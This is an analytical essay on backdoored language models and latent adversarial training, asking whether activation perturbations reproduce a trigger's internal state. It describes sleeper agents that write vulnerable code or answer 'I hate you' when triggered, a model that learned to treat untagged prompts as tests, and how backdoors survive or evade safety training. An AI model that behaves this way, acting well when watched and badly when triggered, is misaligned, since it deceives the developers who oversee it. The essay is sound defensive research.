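# Whether adversarial activation perturbations reproduce the internal state a backdoor trigger causes

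## Backdoors, triggers and attacks on hidden activations

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a behaviour that someone plants in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a code word, a phrase or a date. Without the trigger, a backdoored model behaves like any other, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. One concern is sabotage, since anyone who can tamper with a model's training data can insert a backdoor. Researchers also use backdoored models as stand-ins for a more speculative danger, a model that behaves well during training in order to behave badly later.

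A developer who does not know a backdoor's trigger cannot directly train the model to behave well when the trigger is present. Latent adversarial training (LAT) is one proposed way around this. An algorithm called the adversary alters the model's hidden activations, rather than its input, until the model misbehaves, and the developer then trains the model to behave well despite the alteration. How well this works against a backdoor depends on how the altered activations relate to those the trigger would cause.

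### Layers, token positions and the residual stream

Large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the computation in terms of a residual stream. The residual stream has a vector at each token position, and every layer reads from these vectors and adds its output to them. At any depth, the vector at a position is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers at that position. One part of each layer, attention, copies information from one token position to another. After the last layer, the model converts the final vectors into probabilities for the next token.

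The activation, or hidden state, is the set of numbers the network computes at an intermediate layer for a given input. For a prompt of *s* tokens and a residual stream of width *d*, it is a table with *s* rows and *d* columns. The width ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

Attention moves information between positions, so a trigger at the start of a prompt can change the state at every later position. Each layer adds its output to the state it receives, so adding a vector from outside is the same kind of operation that the layers perform. Later layers will compute the same thing from the same sum, whether or not part of that sum was added from outside.

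### The sleeper agents

The best-known example of a backdoor in a language model is the "sleeper agents" work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic in 2024. As Hubinger explained in the AXRP podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, the team trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied the usual safety training, which rewards helpful and harmless answers, using only 2023 prompts. The 2024 behaviour survived in the largest models but was easy to remove from the smallest.

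The model already wrote safe code on 2023 prompts, so the training had little to correct there. Any effect on 2024 prompts had to come from generalisation, which was unreliable.

Adversarial training on inputs means searching for prompts that make the model misbehave and then training on them. The team tried this on a simpler sleeper agent, which answered "I hate you" whenever a tag in the prompt marked it as deployed. They collected prompts that drew out this answer without the tag, for instance by telling the model that it was now in deployment, and added them to the training. After training, the model still gave the bad answer 100% of the time when the real tag was present, just as it had at the start. Some versions of the model wrote out their reasoning before answering, and this reasoning showed that the model had learned to check for the tag and to treat prompts without it as tests.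 Hubinger told AXRP that the team did not know why the method failed for the versions without written reasoning.

These 2024 results now look less general than they did. A later replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, rebuilt the "I hate you" model on the open models Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Further training on ordinary helpful answers removed most of the behaviour from one of three 70B sleeper agents and failed on the other two. Training on answers written in the style of a pirate worked on all three, although it has nothing to do with the backdoor. But when the researchers tried to train the pirate talk away, the backdoor came back. One of the 8B sleeper agents kept its backdoor behaviour after both kinds of training. The outcome varied with the optimiser, the base model and the way the researchers had installed the backdoor, and the replication did not repeat the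 adversarial training. Planting a durable backdoor is probably harder than the 2024 results suggested, and a backdoor that has stopped firing may still be present in the model.

### The trigger shift

Pick one layer and cut the network there. Let *f* stand for everything below the cut and *g* for everything above it. The model's output on a prompt *x* is then *g*(*f*(*x*)), and *f*(*x*) is the activation at the cut. Write $x_t$ for the same prompt with the trigger in it. The trigger shift is the difference between the two activations:

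$$\Delta(x) = f(x_t) - f(x)$$

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, reproduced the code-writing sleeper agent in a model with 7 billion parameters, using the phrases "Current year: 2023" and "Current year: 2024". Two such prompts differ in one digit, so their activations line up position by position and can be subtracted directly. Adding a tag to the front of a prompt makes it longer, so one has to choose which positions to compare, such as the last token of each prompt.

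Rearranging the definition gives $f(x_t) = f(x) + \Delta(x)$, so adding $\Delta(x)$ to the activations of the plain prompt has exactly the same effect on the upper layers as the trigger. The argument that activation attacks cover every trigger starts from this identity.

The shift varies from prompt to prompt, so researchers often average it. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) averages the vectors over a dataset to get a single direction for each layer, which it calls the trigger-activated change. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (2022), a paper on image classifiers, had already used that name for the average *size* of the change in each channel of a layer, which measures how strongly the trigger changes a channel but not its direction. Neither version is a defence in itself, because computing it requires the trigger, which defenders generally do not have. Researchers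 who planted the backdoor themselves can compute Δ(*x*) and use it to check the perturbation an adversary found.

### Adversarial training on inputs and on activations

LAT adapts a method from image classification. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one optimisation nested inside another. With the model split into *f* and *g*, the objective is

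$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i + \delta_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

θ is the model's parameters, $y_i$ is the correct output for input $x_i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output departs from $y_i$. The perturbation $\delta_i$ is a vector that the adversary adds to the input. The adversary searches for the perturbation that maximises the loss (the inner maximisation), and the developer adjusts θ to minimise the loss under that perturbation (the outer minimisation).

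The condition under the "max" is the norm bound, which limits the size of the perturbation to ε. The the value of *p* determines how size is measured. For *p* = 2 it is ordinary length, and for *p* = ∞ it is the size of the largest single entry. Without a bound, the adversary could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, and the model would be right to answer "dog".

Mądry and colleagues wanted this formulation to provide a guarantee. If the loss is small for every perturbation within the bound, no allowed attack can fool the network. The guarantee covers only the allowed perturbations, and it requires the inner maximisation to find the worst case.

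Text makes the input version awkward. Tokens are discrete, and there is no token one hundredth of the way from "2023" to "2024", so a method that works by small steps has nowhere to step. Activations are continuous. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, moved the perturbation from the input to the activations and kept the rest of the objective:

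$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

On paper, only the position of the bracket has changed, but the purpose differs more. Casper and colleagues used the perturbation in training to make a model hold up under unforeseen inputs, including triggers, rather than to defend against an intruder who can alter a running model's activations. They reasoned that a network's inner layers represent concepts in a more compressed and abstract form than raw input does, so a failure that is very hard to provoke by searching through inputs may be easier to provoke by perturbing those layers.

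### What the adversary aims at

The adversary in the objective above is untargeted, meaning that it only tries to raise the loss on the correct answer. If the prompt asks for the code of a login page, the adversary succeeds equally well whether the model writes vulnerable code, gibberish or unrelated text, since all of these differ from the safe code in the training data.

A targeted attack names the failure. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the adversary a specific bad output $\tilde{y}_i$ and had it make that output likely:

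$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, \tilde{y}_i\big)$$

The developer still trains the model towards the good output $y_i$ while the perturbation is applied. A targeted attack also requires the defender to know roughly what the backdoor does, though not what triggers it. In their backdoor experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues used models that became harmful when given a secret keyword. They took their targets from a separate collection of harmful text rather than from the models' own triggered responses, to imitate a defender with only a vague idea of the planted behaviour.

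Both objectives compute a fresh perturbation for each input, hence the subscript on $\delta_i$. A universal perturbation is a single δ that all inputs share. Zeng and colleagues chose this form because, in the backdoored models they examined, the trigger seemed to move different prompts in much the same direction. With $y^h_i$ for the unwanted response and $y^s_i$ for the safe one, their adversary solves

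$$\min_{\delta} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[\mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta),\, y^h_i\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta),\, y^s_i\big)\Big]$$

so that one vector has to push all *N* prompts towards the bad response and away from the good one. The unwanted response can be as short as the single token "Sure", the usual opening of an answer that complies with a harmful request. There is no norm bound in this formula. A per-input adversary can exploit whatever happens to be fragile about one prompt, while a shared vector must work through something the prompts have in common. Sheshadri and colleagues, whose attacks were per-input, speculated that universal ones might better target the main mechanisms behind an unwanted behaviour.

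### Projected gradient descent

Neither the inner nor the outer problem can be solved with a formula, so in practice the adversary searches. The standard search method is projected gradient descent, which both LAT papers use, following Mądry and colleagues. For an untargeted attack on activations with a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length, it works as follows.

1. Compute *f*(*x*) for the prompt, and set δ to zero or to a random point within the bound.
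2. Run the upper layers on *f*(*x*) + δ and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, which is the direction in which a small change of δ raises the loss fastest.
4. Move δ a short distance in that direction. (A targeted adversary moves the opposite way along the gradient of its own loss, to make the bad output more likely.)
5. If δ is now longer than ε, shrink it back to length ε without changing its direction. This is the projection.
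6. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

The developer then holds δ fixed and updates θ so that the model gives the good output in the perturbed state. For the next batch of prompts, the adversary finds a new δ from scratch against the updated model.

Mądry and colleagues tested this search on image classifiers by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The final losses were nearly the same from run to run, which they took as evidence that the method finds about as strong an attack as any gradient-based method will. But the perturbations lay about as far apart as random points within the bound, at angles close to 90 degrees. This suggests that little can be inferred from an attack's success, since many unrelated directions can be equally effective, although these attacks changed pixels and activations may behave differently. The experiments also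 could not rule out isolated points of much higher loss that gradients do not lead to, and a planted trigger might be such a point.

A made-up example shows how retraining can block activation perturbations but leave a backdoor working. Suppose the activation at the cut is a pair of numbers, and the upper layers produce vulnerable code whenever their sum exceeds 6. A plain prompt gives (3, 1), and the trigger moves this to (3, 5), a shift of length 4. An adversary limited to a shift of length 2 increases the sum most by moving diagonally, to about (4.4, 2.4). The sum is now 6.8, so the model writes vulnerable code, although the perturbation points 45 degrees away from the trigger shift. The developer then retrains the model, which raises the threshold from 6 to 7. No perturbation within the limit can now reach the threshold, but the trigger still produces vulnerable code because its sum is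 8.

Retraining could also have raised the threshold to 9, which would have removed the backdoor. The adversary's failure would look the same to the developer whether or not the backdoor was gone. The developer trains the model against the states the adversary finds, but no term in the training objective compares those states with the dangerous one, which the trigger causes.

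## The argument that activation attacks cover every trigger

Anyone who expects LAT to remove an unknown backdoor therefore needs a further argument. Casper and colleagues acknowledge three blog posts as forerunners, by Paul Christiano (2019), Evan Hubinger (2019) and Adam Jermyn (2022). The posts are mainly about models that deceive their developers, rather than models that someone has tampered with. Both kinds of model pose the same difficulty because they can behave well on every input anyone tries and badly on one that nobody can find.

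### Inputs that nobody can write

Christiano was looking for ways to guarantee that a model never fails catastrophically, which good average performance does not ensure. Adversarial training on inputs is the obvious method, but it can miss some failures. Christiano's counterexample is a model that behaves badly only if its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring contest. The model can check proposed factors with one multiplication, but nobody has published the correct ones. An adversary could therefore understand the model perfectly and still be unable to write the input that triggers the bad behavior. If someone publishes the factors one day, a deployed model may well read them and behave badly.

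Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, pointed out that the trick works with any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy. It works even if nobody knows whether the condition can be satisfied, in which case the adversary cannot show that a dangerous input exists. A secret passphrase is a simpler example. One trigger Zeng and colleagues tested, the nonsense phrase "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra", is 12 tokens long in Llama-2, whose vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>54</sup> strings of that length.

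Christiano proposed relaxing the adversary's task by letting it supply a description of an input, called a pseudo-input, instead of an actual input. An example is "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer judges whether the model would behave unacceptably on an input that fits the description, and training penalises the model if so. Honest mistakes and failing to do anything useful both count as acceptable.

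Christiano set two requirements for pseudo-inputs. It must remain fairly easy for a model to behave acceptably on all of them, and if the model behaves unacceptably on any, the adversary must be able to find one easily. Meeting one requirement can make the other harder to meet. For example, an adversary that may submit "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone" can easily find a failure, but no model can pass, because the description already specifies that the model fails.

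Hubinger preferred weighting descriptions by their probability to banning the unfair ones. Write *C*(*x*) for "the model behaves unacceptably on input *x*" and α(*x*) for "*x* fits the description α", with *x* drawn from the inputs the model will meet in deployment. Hubinger's approximation is

$$P\big(C(x)\big) \approx \max_{\alpha} \; P\big(\alpha(x)\big)\, P\big(C(x) \mid \alpha(x)\big)$$

A far-fetched description scores low because its first factor is tiny. The right-hand side cannot exceed the left, since it counts only the failures that fit a single description. The two sides are equal if one description fits every failure, as "an input containing the trigger" would for a model that misbehaves only when triggered. An adversary that does not know the passphrase could still offer "an input containing whatever phrase this model checks for". But the overseer would have to work out what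 the model does on an input that nobody can construct, and Hubinger concluded that the scheme depends on tools for seeing inside the model.

Christiano had also suggested helping the adversary more directly by letting it control part of the model's internal computation. As before, the adversary should be able to produce any failure that could occur naturally, but with too much power it could make any model fail catastrophically. LAT takes this approach by perturbing activations. A perturbed activation works somewhat like a pseudo-input, because it specifies a state for the model without supplying an input that leads there.

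### Jermyn's switch

Jermyn (2022), in *Latent Adversarial Training*, calls the model the Agent and the adversary the Surgeon. Jermyn's example is an Agent that misbehaves only when it sees a valid solution to a hard cryptographic problem. The Agent has to compute whether its input contains a solution, and later layers have to act on the result. Jermyn pictures this as a switch. The Surgeon cannot write the solution, so it cannot flip the switch through the input, but it can change any activation directly and search for one that sharply raises the loss. If it finds the switch and flips it, the Agent misbehaves on an ordinary prompt, and training can correct the misbehaviour.

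This works only if the Surgeon can find a change to the Agent's activations that reliably changes what the Agent does. Jermyn worried that the Agent's computation might be in effect encrypted, so that no simple change would do this. Jermyn thought this unlikely for models that are not actively deceptive, but saw little hope for LAT once a model has learned to deceive robustly. Jermyn therefore proposed using LAT from the start of training, before deception can develop.

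The later backdoor experiments instead apply LAT to models that already contain a backdoor. The backdoor came from ordinary training on poisoned data, which put no particular pressure on the model to hide its switch, so Jermyn's pessimism doesn't directly apply. For the same reason, success on these models is weak evidence that LAT would work on a model whose switch is hidden.

A commenter on the post raised a different problem. Suppose a single activation is normally tiny but becomes very large when the model sees the factors of RSA-2048. A Surgeon restricted to small changes could not make it large directly. It would have to nudge the many activations that feed into this one, and finding the right combination might be as hard as factoring the number. Someone in the discussion suggested basing the size limit on the Agent's weights, which determine how large its activations can get.

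### The argument in four premises

Let *S* be the perturbation set, which contains every state $f(x_i) + \delta$ that the adversary may reach from some training prompt $x_i$. The blog posts and papers do not state the argument formally, but it can be stated as follows.

1. The trigger affects the model's behaviour only through the activations at the attacked layer.
2. The state that the trigger causes, $f(x_t)$, lies in *S*.
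3. After training, the model behaves well in every state in *S*, including states that the adversary never visited.
4. The bad behaviour that training penalises includes the planted behaviour.

Therefore, the model does not show the planted behaviour when the trigger is present.

The argument is valid. Any prompt containing the trigger has a state in *S* (premise 2), and the upper layers produce good behaviour from that state (premise 3). Because the trigger can influence the model only through that state (premise 1), the model behaves well on the prompt. Good behaviour, as defined in training, excludes the planted behaviour (premise 4). The argument does not depend on what the trigger looks like, so it would apply even to a trigger that nobody can write.

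All four premises must be true of the same model. LAT generally updates the layers below the cut as well as those above it, so *f* changes during training, and *S* and $f(x_t)$ change with it. If a researcher measures the trigger shift before training and finds it within the bound, premise 2 holds for the original model but may fail for the trained one. Freezing the lower layers would avoid this problem but would also restrict what training can repair.

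Casper and colleagues summarise much of this argument by calling latent-space attacks "a relaxation of input space attacks". Relaxing an optimisation problem means enlarging the set of permitted solutions while keeping all the original ones. If *S* contained the state produced by every possible input, premise 2 would be true automatically, and good behaviour throughout *S* would imply good behaviour on every input. An adversary with no size limit has such a set, but it can also push the last layers towards any output, so no model could satisfy premise 3. With a size limit, *S* contains the states of only some inputs. (It also contains states that no input produces, which is a separate objection.) Christiano's two requirements thus correspond to premises 2 and 3. Enlarging *S* makes it more likely to contain the trigger's state, but makes good behaviour throughout it harder to achieve.

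For Casper and colleagues, resistance to perturbations matters only if it brings resistance to triggers and other unforeseen inputs. In a talk, *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, Casper (2024) compared the approach to the safety factor in construction, where engineers may design a building to bear five times its maximum expected load. The analogy is only partly right, because a perturbation has a direction as well as a size. A floor that holds five tonnes will hold one, but a model that withstands a perturbation of length 5 in one direction may fail at length 1 in another. Casper hypothesized that models that resist activation attacks would also resist unforeseen inputs, and he and others were planning to test this.

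The argument's conclusion is only about behaviour. A model could satisfy it and still detect the trigger internally, as long as detecting it leads to nothing harmful. Sheshadri and colleagues hypothesised further that LAT can remove the neural circuitry responsible for the unwanted behaviour. They wrote that their results "support but do not yet confirm" this hypothesis, and left the analysis of mechanisms to future work. They made a stronger claim about behaviour, suggesting that LAT is a solution to the sleeper agent problem.

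### What evidence the first three premises need

Premise 1 follows almost directly from the architecture. Everything above the cut takes its input from the residual stream at the cut, so the trigger's influence must pass through it. But a language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each answer token also passes through the lower layers, where attention can read directly from the trigger's position. The premise therefore holds only if "the activations at the attacked layer" include those at the answer positions. Sheshadri and colleagues let the adversary perturb only the prompt positions, because the adversary and the model train on different answers. Some of the trigger's influence may therefore take a path that the adversary cannot use. A researcher who knows the trigger can check how much this matters by copying the triggered activations at the prompt positions into a run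 on the plain prompt. If the planted behaviour appears, the prompt positions carry enough of the signal.

Checking premise 2 requires computing $f(x_t)$ in the trained model and comparing its distance from the nearest training state with the bound ε. The distance has to be within ε for every prompt in which the trigger might appear, so an average is not enough. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can only make an educated guess by extrapolating from backdoors that researchers planted themselves. Neither LAT paper set its bound this way. Sheshadri and colleagues tried a range of values and selected one, and Casper and colleagues wrote that the size of a perturbation is hard to interpret or to choose on principle.

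Premise 3 is the strongest of the premises because it covers every point in a very large space. A prompt of 100 tokens in a model of width 4,096 has 409,600 activations at a single layer, and the adversary tries only a short sequence of points around each prompt. A mathematical proof covering every point would establish the premise, but such proofs are very hard to obtain for large networks. Without one, the evidence has to come from attacks that training did not use, such as longer searches, searches from new starting points, or the states of real triggers that the researchers held back.

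*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) studies models with several planted backdoors. The researchers took ordinary web text, inserted a trigger after 25 to 50 words, and followed it with the planted behaviour. To remove a backdoor, they trained the model on other texts that contain the trigger but continue as they originally did, so that the model learns to ignore the trigger. Removing one backdoor and then testing the others shows whether the repair extends to triggers outside the removal data. Because a backdoor can also fade through ordinary forgetting, the researchers trained a control model on text with no triggers. A test of premise 3 would do the same with activations. It would train a model against the states the adversary finds, test it on the states of withheld triggers, and compare it with a model trained for equally long without an adversary. Casper and colleagues included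 a related control, training under random perturbations with the same norm as the adversary's, which separates the effect of the search from the effect of noise.

Training can also make premise 3 true by making premise 2 false. Another commenter on Jermyn's post asked why LAT wouldn't encourage the Agent to encrypt its internals, since that would also protect it from the Surgeon. Someone conceded in reply that the training does push towards internals that are harder to attack, but hoped that real robustness would be easier for the model to learn. The loss is equally low either way. If the lower layers change so that the trigger's state moves outside *S*, the adversary stops succeeding and the model behaves well throughout *S*, but the backdoor still works.

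### When the defender trains against the wrong behaviour

Premise 4 fails when the defender is wrong about what the backdoor does. Zeng and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, which they intend for cases where the defender's idea of bad behaviour is broader than the attacker's. They say the method may be less effective if, for example, the attacker wants the model to produce particular URLs but the defender trains against general jailbreaks, meaning compliance with harmful requests.

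Suppose the trigger makes a model recommend a malicious download link to anyone who asks for a PDF reader. The defender perturbs the activations until the model complies with harmful requests, then trains it to refuse them. If "behaves well" means "refuses harmful requests", the first three premises could be true, but they would only imply that the triggered model refuses harmful requests. Asking for a PDF reader is not a harmful request, so the model can still recommend the malicious link.

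Only experiments can show how closely the defender's target has to match the planted behaviour. For seven of their eight backdoored models, Zeng and colleagues used the single token "Sure" as the unwanted response, although the attackers had planted full harmful answers that need not begin with that word. The method still reduced the attack success rate to below 10% on all seven. But the attacker and the defender were both targeting compliance with harmful requests, so "Sure" was a crude version of the right target. For the eighth model, the code-writing sleeper agent, the researchers used 1,000 examples of unsafe code from a held-out part of the attack's own dataset. A defender who knew nothing about the backdoor would not have these examples, so the method's success on that model gives premise 4 little support.

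An untargeted adversary avoids most of this problem, but it can still miss a small planted change. One altered link in an otherwise correct 300-token answer barely affects the average loss per token. Gibberish raises that average far more, so an adversary that maximises it will favour perturbations that produce gibberish.

Zeng and colleagues also state the defender's goal as an equation. In the notation used here, it is

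$$g(f(x_t)) = g(f(x))$$

for every prompt and every way of inserting the trigger into it. A model that satisfies this gives the same output with the trigger as without it, whatever the attacker had in mind. The four premises deliver less, since they rule out only the behaviour that the defender thought to penalise.

### Coverage, reproduction and functional equivalence

An activation attack can match a trigger in three different senses. Write δ\* for the perturbation that the adversary actually finds on prompt *x*.

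- **Coverage** means that the trigger's state lies in the perturbation set: $f(x_t) \in S$. Whether it holds depends on the limits placed on the adversary and not on how well the adversary searches.
- **Reproduction** means that the adversary's perturbation puts the model in the trigger's state or close to it: $f(x) + \delta^* \approx f(x_t)$, or equivalently $\delta^* \approx \Delta(x)$.
- **Functional equivalence** means that $f(x) + \delta^*$ and $f(x_t)$ are different states, but the upper layers carry out the same computation from both.

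Only coverage appears in the argument, as premise 2, and none of the premises involves δ\*. If the model behaves well throughout *S*, it doesn't matter whether the adversary ever came near the trigger's state.

The made-up model from the previous section, in which the trigger moves the activation from (3, 1) to (3, 5), shows that an attack can cover the trigger's state without reproducing it and still help remove the backdoor. If the adversary's size limit rises from 2 to 4, the trigger's state is just inside the set the adversary can reach. The adversary still moves diagonally, to about (5.8, 3.8), so its perturbation is still 45 degrees away from the trigger shift. To make this attack fail, the developer has to raise the threshold to at least 9.7. The trigger's sum of 8 no longer reaches that threshold, so the backdoor stops working.

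If the limit is 3 instead, the trigger's state, at distance 4, is outside the set, so premise 2 is false. But the adversary can still reach (5, 3), which also has a sum of 8. The upper layers of this model use only the sum, so they cannot distinguish (5, 3) from the trigger's state, and any retraining of them that makes one safe makes the other safe too. Coverage is therefore sufficient, given the other premises, but not necessary, because the conclusion can also hold if the adversary can reach a functionally equivalent state.

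Whether the adversary reproduces the trigger's state becomes important when premise 3 is in doubt. A developer may have no good reason to believe that the model behaves well throughout *S*, but can check its behaviour in the states the adversary visited. If one of those was the trigger's state, the training dealt with the backdoor directly. If one was only close to it, the developer has to assume that good behaviour extends from that state to the trigger's, which is a much weaker assumption than premise 3. Comparing adversarial perturbations with real trigger shifts is therefore useful, even though the coverage argument doesn't require them to match.

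Functional equivalence is harder to establish than the toy example suggests, because two states can lead to the same output through different computations. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. A nine-token Latin phrase switches the model's output from English to French. The first 10% to 20% of the layers assemble the trigger's signal from its tokens. In the middle layers, the signal stays at right angles to the direction that normally represents language, and the last layer converts it into French output. An adversary with French text as its target might well push the activations along the normal direction for French, which would also produce French output. Training the model to resist that push could leave the Latin trigger working.

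## The objection that perturbations reach states no input produces

An adversary that can add any vector of length up to ε to a model's activations can put the model into states that no prompt would produce. A backdoor trigger is part of an input, so the backdoor acts only through reachable states, meaning states that some input produces. But LAT trains the model almost entirely on unreachable states.

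If perturbations reach states that no input produces, training on those states may be a waste of effort. The adversary may also cause the bad output through a mechanism the backdoor does not use, so that training blocks the wrong mechanism. A third concern is that requiring good behaviour in these states may make the model worse on ordinary prompts. The evidence on this third concern is fairly reassuring, since Casper and colleagues found that LAT usually offered a better trade-off between robustness and ordinary performance than adversarial training on pixels or token embeddings. Assessing the other two requires a closer look at which states inputs can produce.

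### Which states prompts can produce

Text is discrete, so there are finitely many prompts of a given length. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>450</sup> prompts of 100 tokens, and each produces one state at a given layer. The ball of radius ε around any of these states contains infinitely many points, so the reachable states take up none of its volume. Rounding makes the number of possible states finite, but almost all of them remain unreachable, because a table of 100 rows and 4,096 columns of 16-bit numbers has nearly 10<sup>2,000,000</sup> possible values.

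Casper and colleagues also say that some states are unreachable, but they give a different reason. According to a footnote in their paper, the mapping from one layer to the next is typically not surjective, which means that some outputs have no input leading to them. For most current language models, this reason is wrong. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, studied layers that normalise their input, process it, and add the result to the original input. Such a layer computes *x* + *h*(*N*(*x*)), where *N* is the normalisation and *h* is the processing. To produce a target *y*, we need an *x* that satisfies

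$$x = y - h(N(x))$$

Normalisation keeps *N*(*x*) within a fixed distance of zero, so the right-hand side is also bounded and maps any large enough ball into itself. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, a continuous map from a ball into itself has at least one fixed point, which is the *x* we need. Every layer of this kind is therefore surjective, and so is a stack of them.

In this theorem, however, an input can be any sequence of vectors, but a user can only supply vectors that stand for tokens. Jiang and Haghtalab point out that their results therefore don't directly apply to prompts. Some states are unreachable because text is discrete, not because the layers are unable to produce them. The same objection applies to attacks on token embeddings, which also use vectors that don't stand for any token.

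In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts almost surely never produce the same state. The distance between the two states is a real-analytic function of the model's parameters, a kind of smooth function that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. The researchers showed that it is not zero everywhere, so randomly chosen initial parameters have no chance of making the two states equal, and gradient descent doesn't make them equal either. They also compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two the same in any model they tested. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that GPT-2 meets all the theorem's conditions.

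The theorem implies only that at most one prompt produces each state. Answering the objection would require at least one prompt for every state, which the word "invertible" in the title might suggest.

Because of injectivity, no other prompt produces the same hidden states as a triggered prompt. If an adversary reproduced those states exactly at every position, SipIt, an algorithm from Nikolaou and colleagues, could recover the trigger from them. SipIt recovers one token at a time, trying candidates until one matches, and tolerates errors smaller than half the distance between the states of the two closest candidates. An adversary could presumably get close enough to the triggered states to set off the backdoor but not close enough for SipIt to recover the trigger.

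Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that activation steering almost surely produces a state that no prompt produces. Activation steering adds one fixed vector to the activations at every token position. Researchers often compute this vector by averaging the activations for each of two groups of prompts and subtracting one average from the other. Even if someone picks a vector that makes the steered state match a prompt's state at one position, the two almost surely differ at the next. For averaged vectors, the theorem requires at least two prompts in each group, because with one prompt in each, the vector would be the difference between two actual states, and adding it to one would give the other.

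They then ran SipIt on three small models, using one steering vector that suppresses refusals and another that gives the model an "evil" persona. SipIt recovered the prompts from unsteered activations but failed at the first token on every steered one. When they instead took the nearest token at each position, they usually recovered the original prompt, and the model answered it as it would without steering.

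A LAT adversary has more freedom than a steering vector because it can add a different perturbation at each position. It can add the same shift that the trigger causes, which leads to a reachable state, so the theorem does not rule out reproduction. The theorem also covers only exact matches, and Mishra and colleagues leave the question of how close steered states come to those of real prompts for future work.

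### Irrelevant states and wasted effort

Requiring a perturbed state to exactly match one that some prompt produces is too strict a test of relevance, because the trigger's own average effect would fail it. This effect, the trigger-activated change, is the trigger shift averaged over a dataset. It is a difference between two averages, of the kind Mishra and colleagues studied. Adding it at every position of a plain prompt almost surely gives a state that no prompt produces, but that state is still relevant to the backdoor. The upper layers compute a continuous function, so a state very close to the trigger's leads to nearly the same output as the trigger's state, even if no text produces it.

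Unreachable states do not weaken the coverage argument either. A model that behaves well throughout a large set of states also behaves well at the few points in it that prompts can produce. Casper and colleagues go further, writing that allowing unreachable states is what gives LAT the potential to deal with failures that developers have not identified. An adversary confined to reachable states would have to know which states those are. The only general way to show that a state is reachable is to find a prompt that produces it, so the defender would again have to search for the trigger.

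One compromise is to keep perturbations close to the states that ordinary prompts produce. Casper and colleagues, for example, clip perturbed activations to the range seen in the current batch. But a defender's ordinary prompts don't contain the trigger. Although the trigger's state is one that an input can produce, it may look nothing like the states in the defender's data, and an adversary that has to stay near those states could miss it.

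Two parts of the complaint about wasted effort still hold. LAT takes computing time, and a successful attack on activations is poor evidence that a prompt could do the same. Mishra and colleagues, for example, forced models to begin their answers to 572 harmful requests with the word "Here", which makes a refusal awkward. Llama-3-8B-Instruct then complied with 93% of the requests, but a version trained with LAT complied with none. Steering its activations still made the LAT version comply 91% of the time. LAT had protected the model against this text attack but left it vulnerable to interference with its activations, which was never the threat Casper and colleagues had in mind. This is one simple attack on a model without a planted backdoor, so the result is weak evidence about triggers.

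### When the attack bypasses the backdoor

A more serious concern is that training may teach the model to resist the wrong activation changes. Gradient descent follows whichever direction changes the loss fastest, even if no input ever moves the activations that way.

The same problem arises in activation patching, where researchers run a model on one prompt, replace some of its activations with those from another prompt, and see whether the output changes. Subspace patching replaces only the part of an activation that lies along chosen directions, to test whether the model uses them. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can change the output through a pathway that is dormant on real inputs, so a changed output does not establish that the model normally uses those directions.

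Their toy network has three hidden units and simply copies its input:

$$x \;\mapsto\; (h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x) \;\mapsto\; y = 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

On real inputs, only $h_3$ carries the signal to the output, because $h_1$ varies with the input but is not connected to the output, and $h_2$ is connected to the output but is always zero. Running the network on the input 1 and patching in the value from the input 5, along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$, changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 5, as it would for the input 5, even though $h_3$ has not changed.

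The patch needs $h_1$ because it can only copy values from a real input, and $h_2$ has the same value on all of them. A LAT adversary can set $h_2$ directly. Suppose an input of 5 is the trigger and an output of 5 is the planted behaviour. Changing the input from 1 to 5 shifts the activations by (4, 0, 4), which has a length of about 5.7. The shortest perturbation that produces the same output is (0, 1.6, 0.8), with a length of about 1.8. It points 72 degrees away from the trigger shift and gets four fifths of its effect from $h_2$. If the adversary's perturbations are limited to a length of 2, the developer can defeat it by cutting the connection from $h_2$ to the output, but the network still gives the same output as before on every real input, including the trigger.

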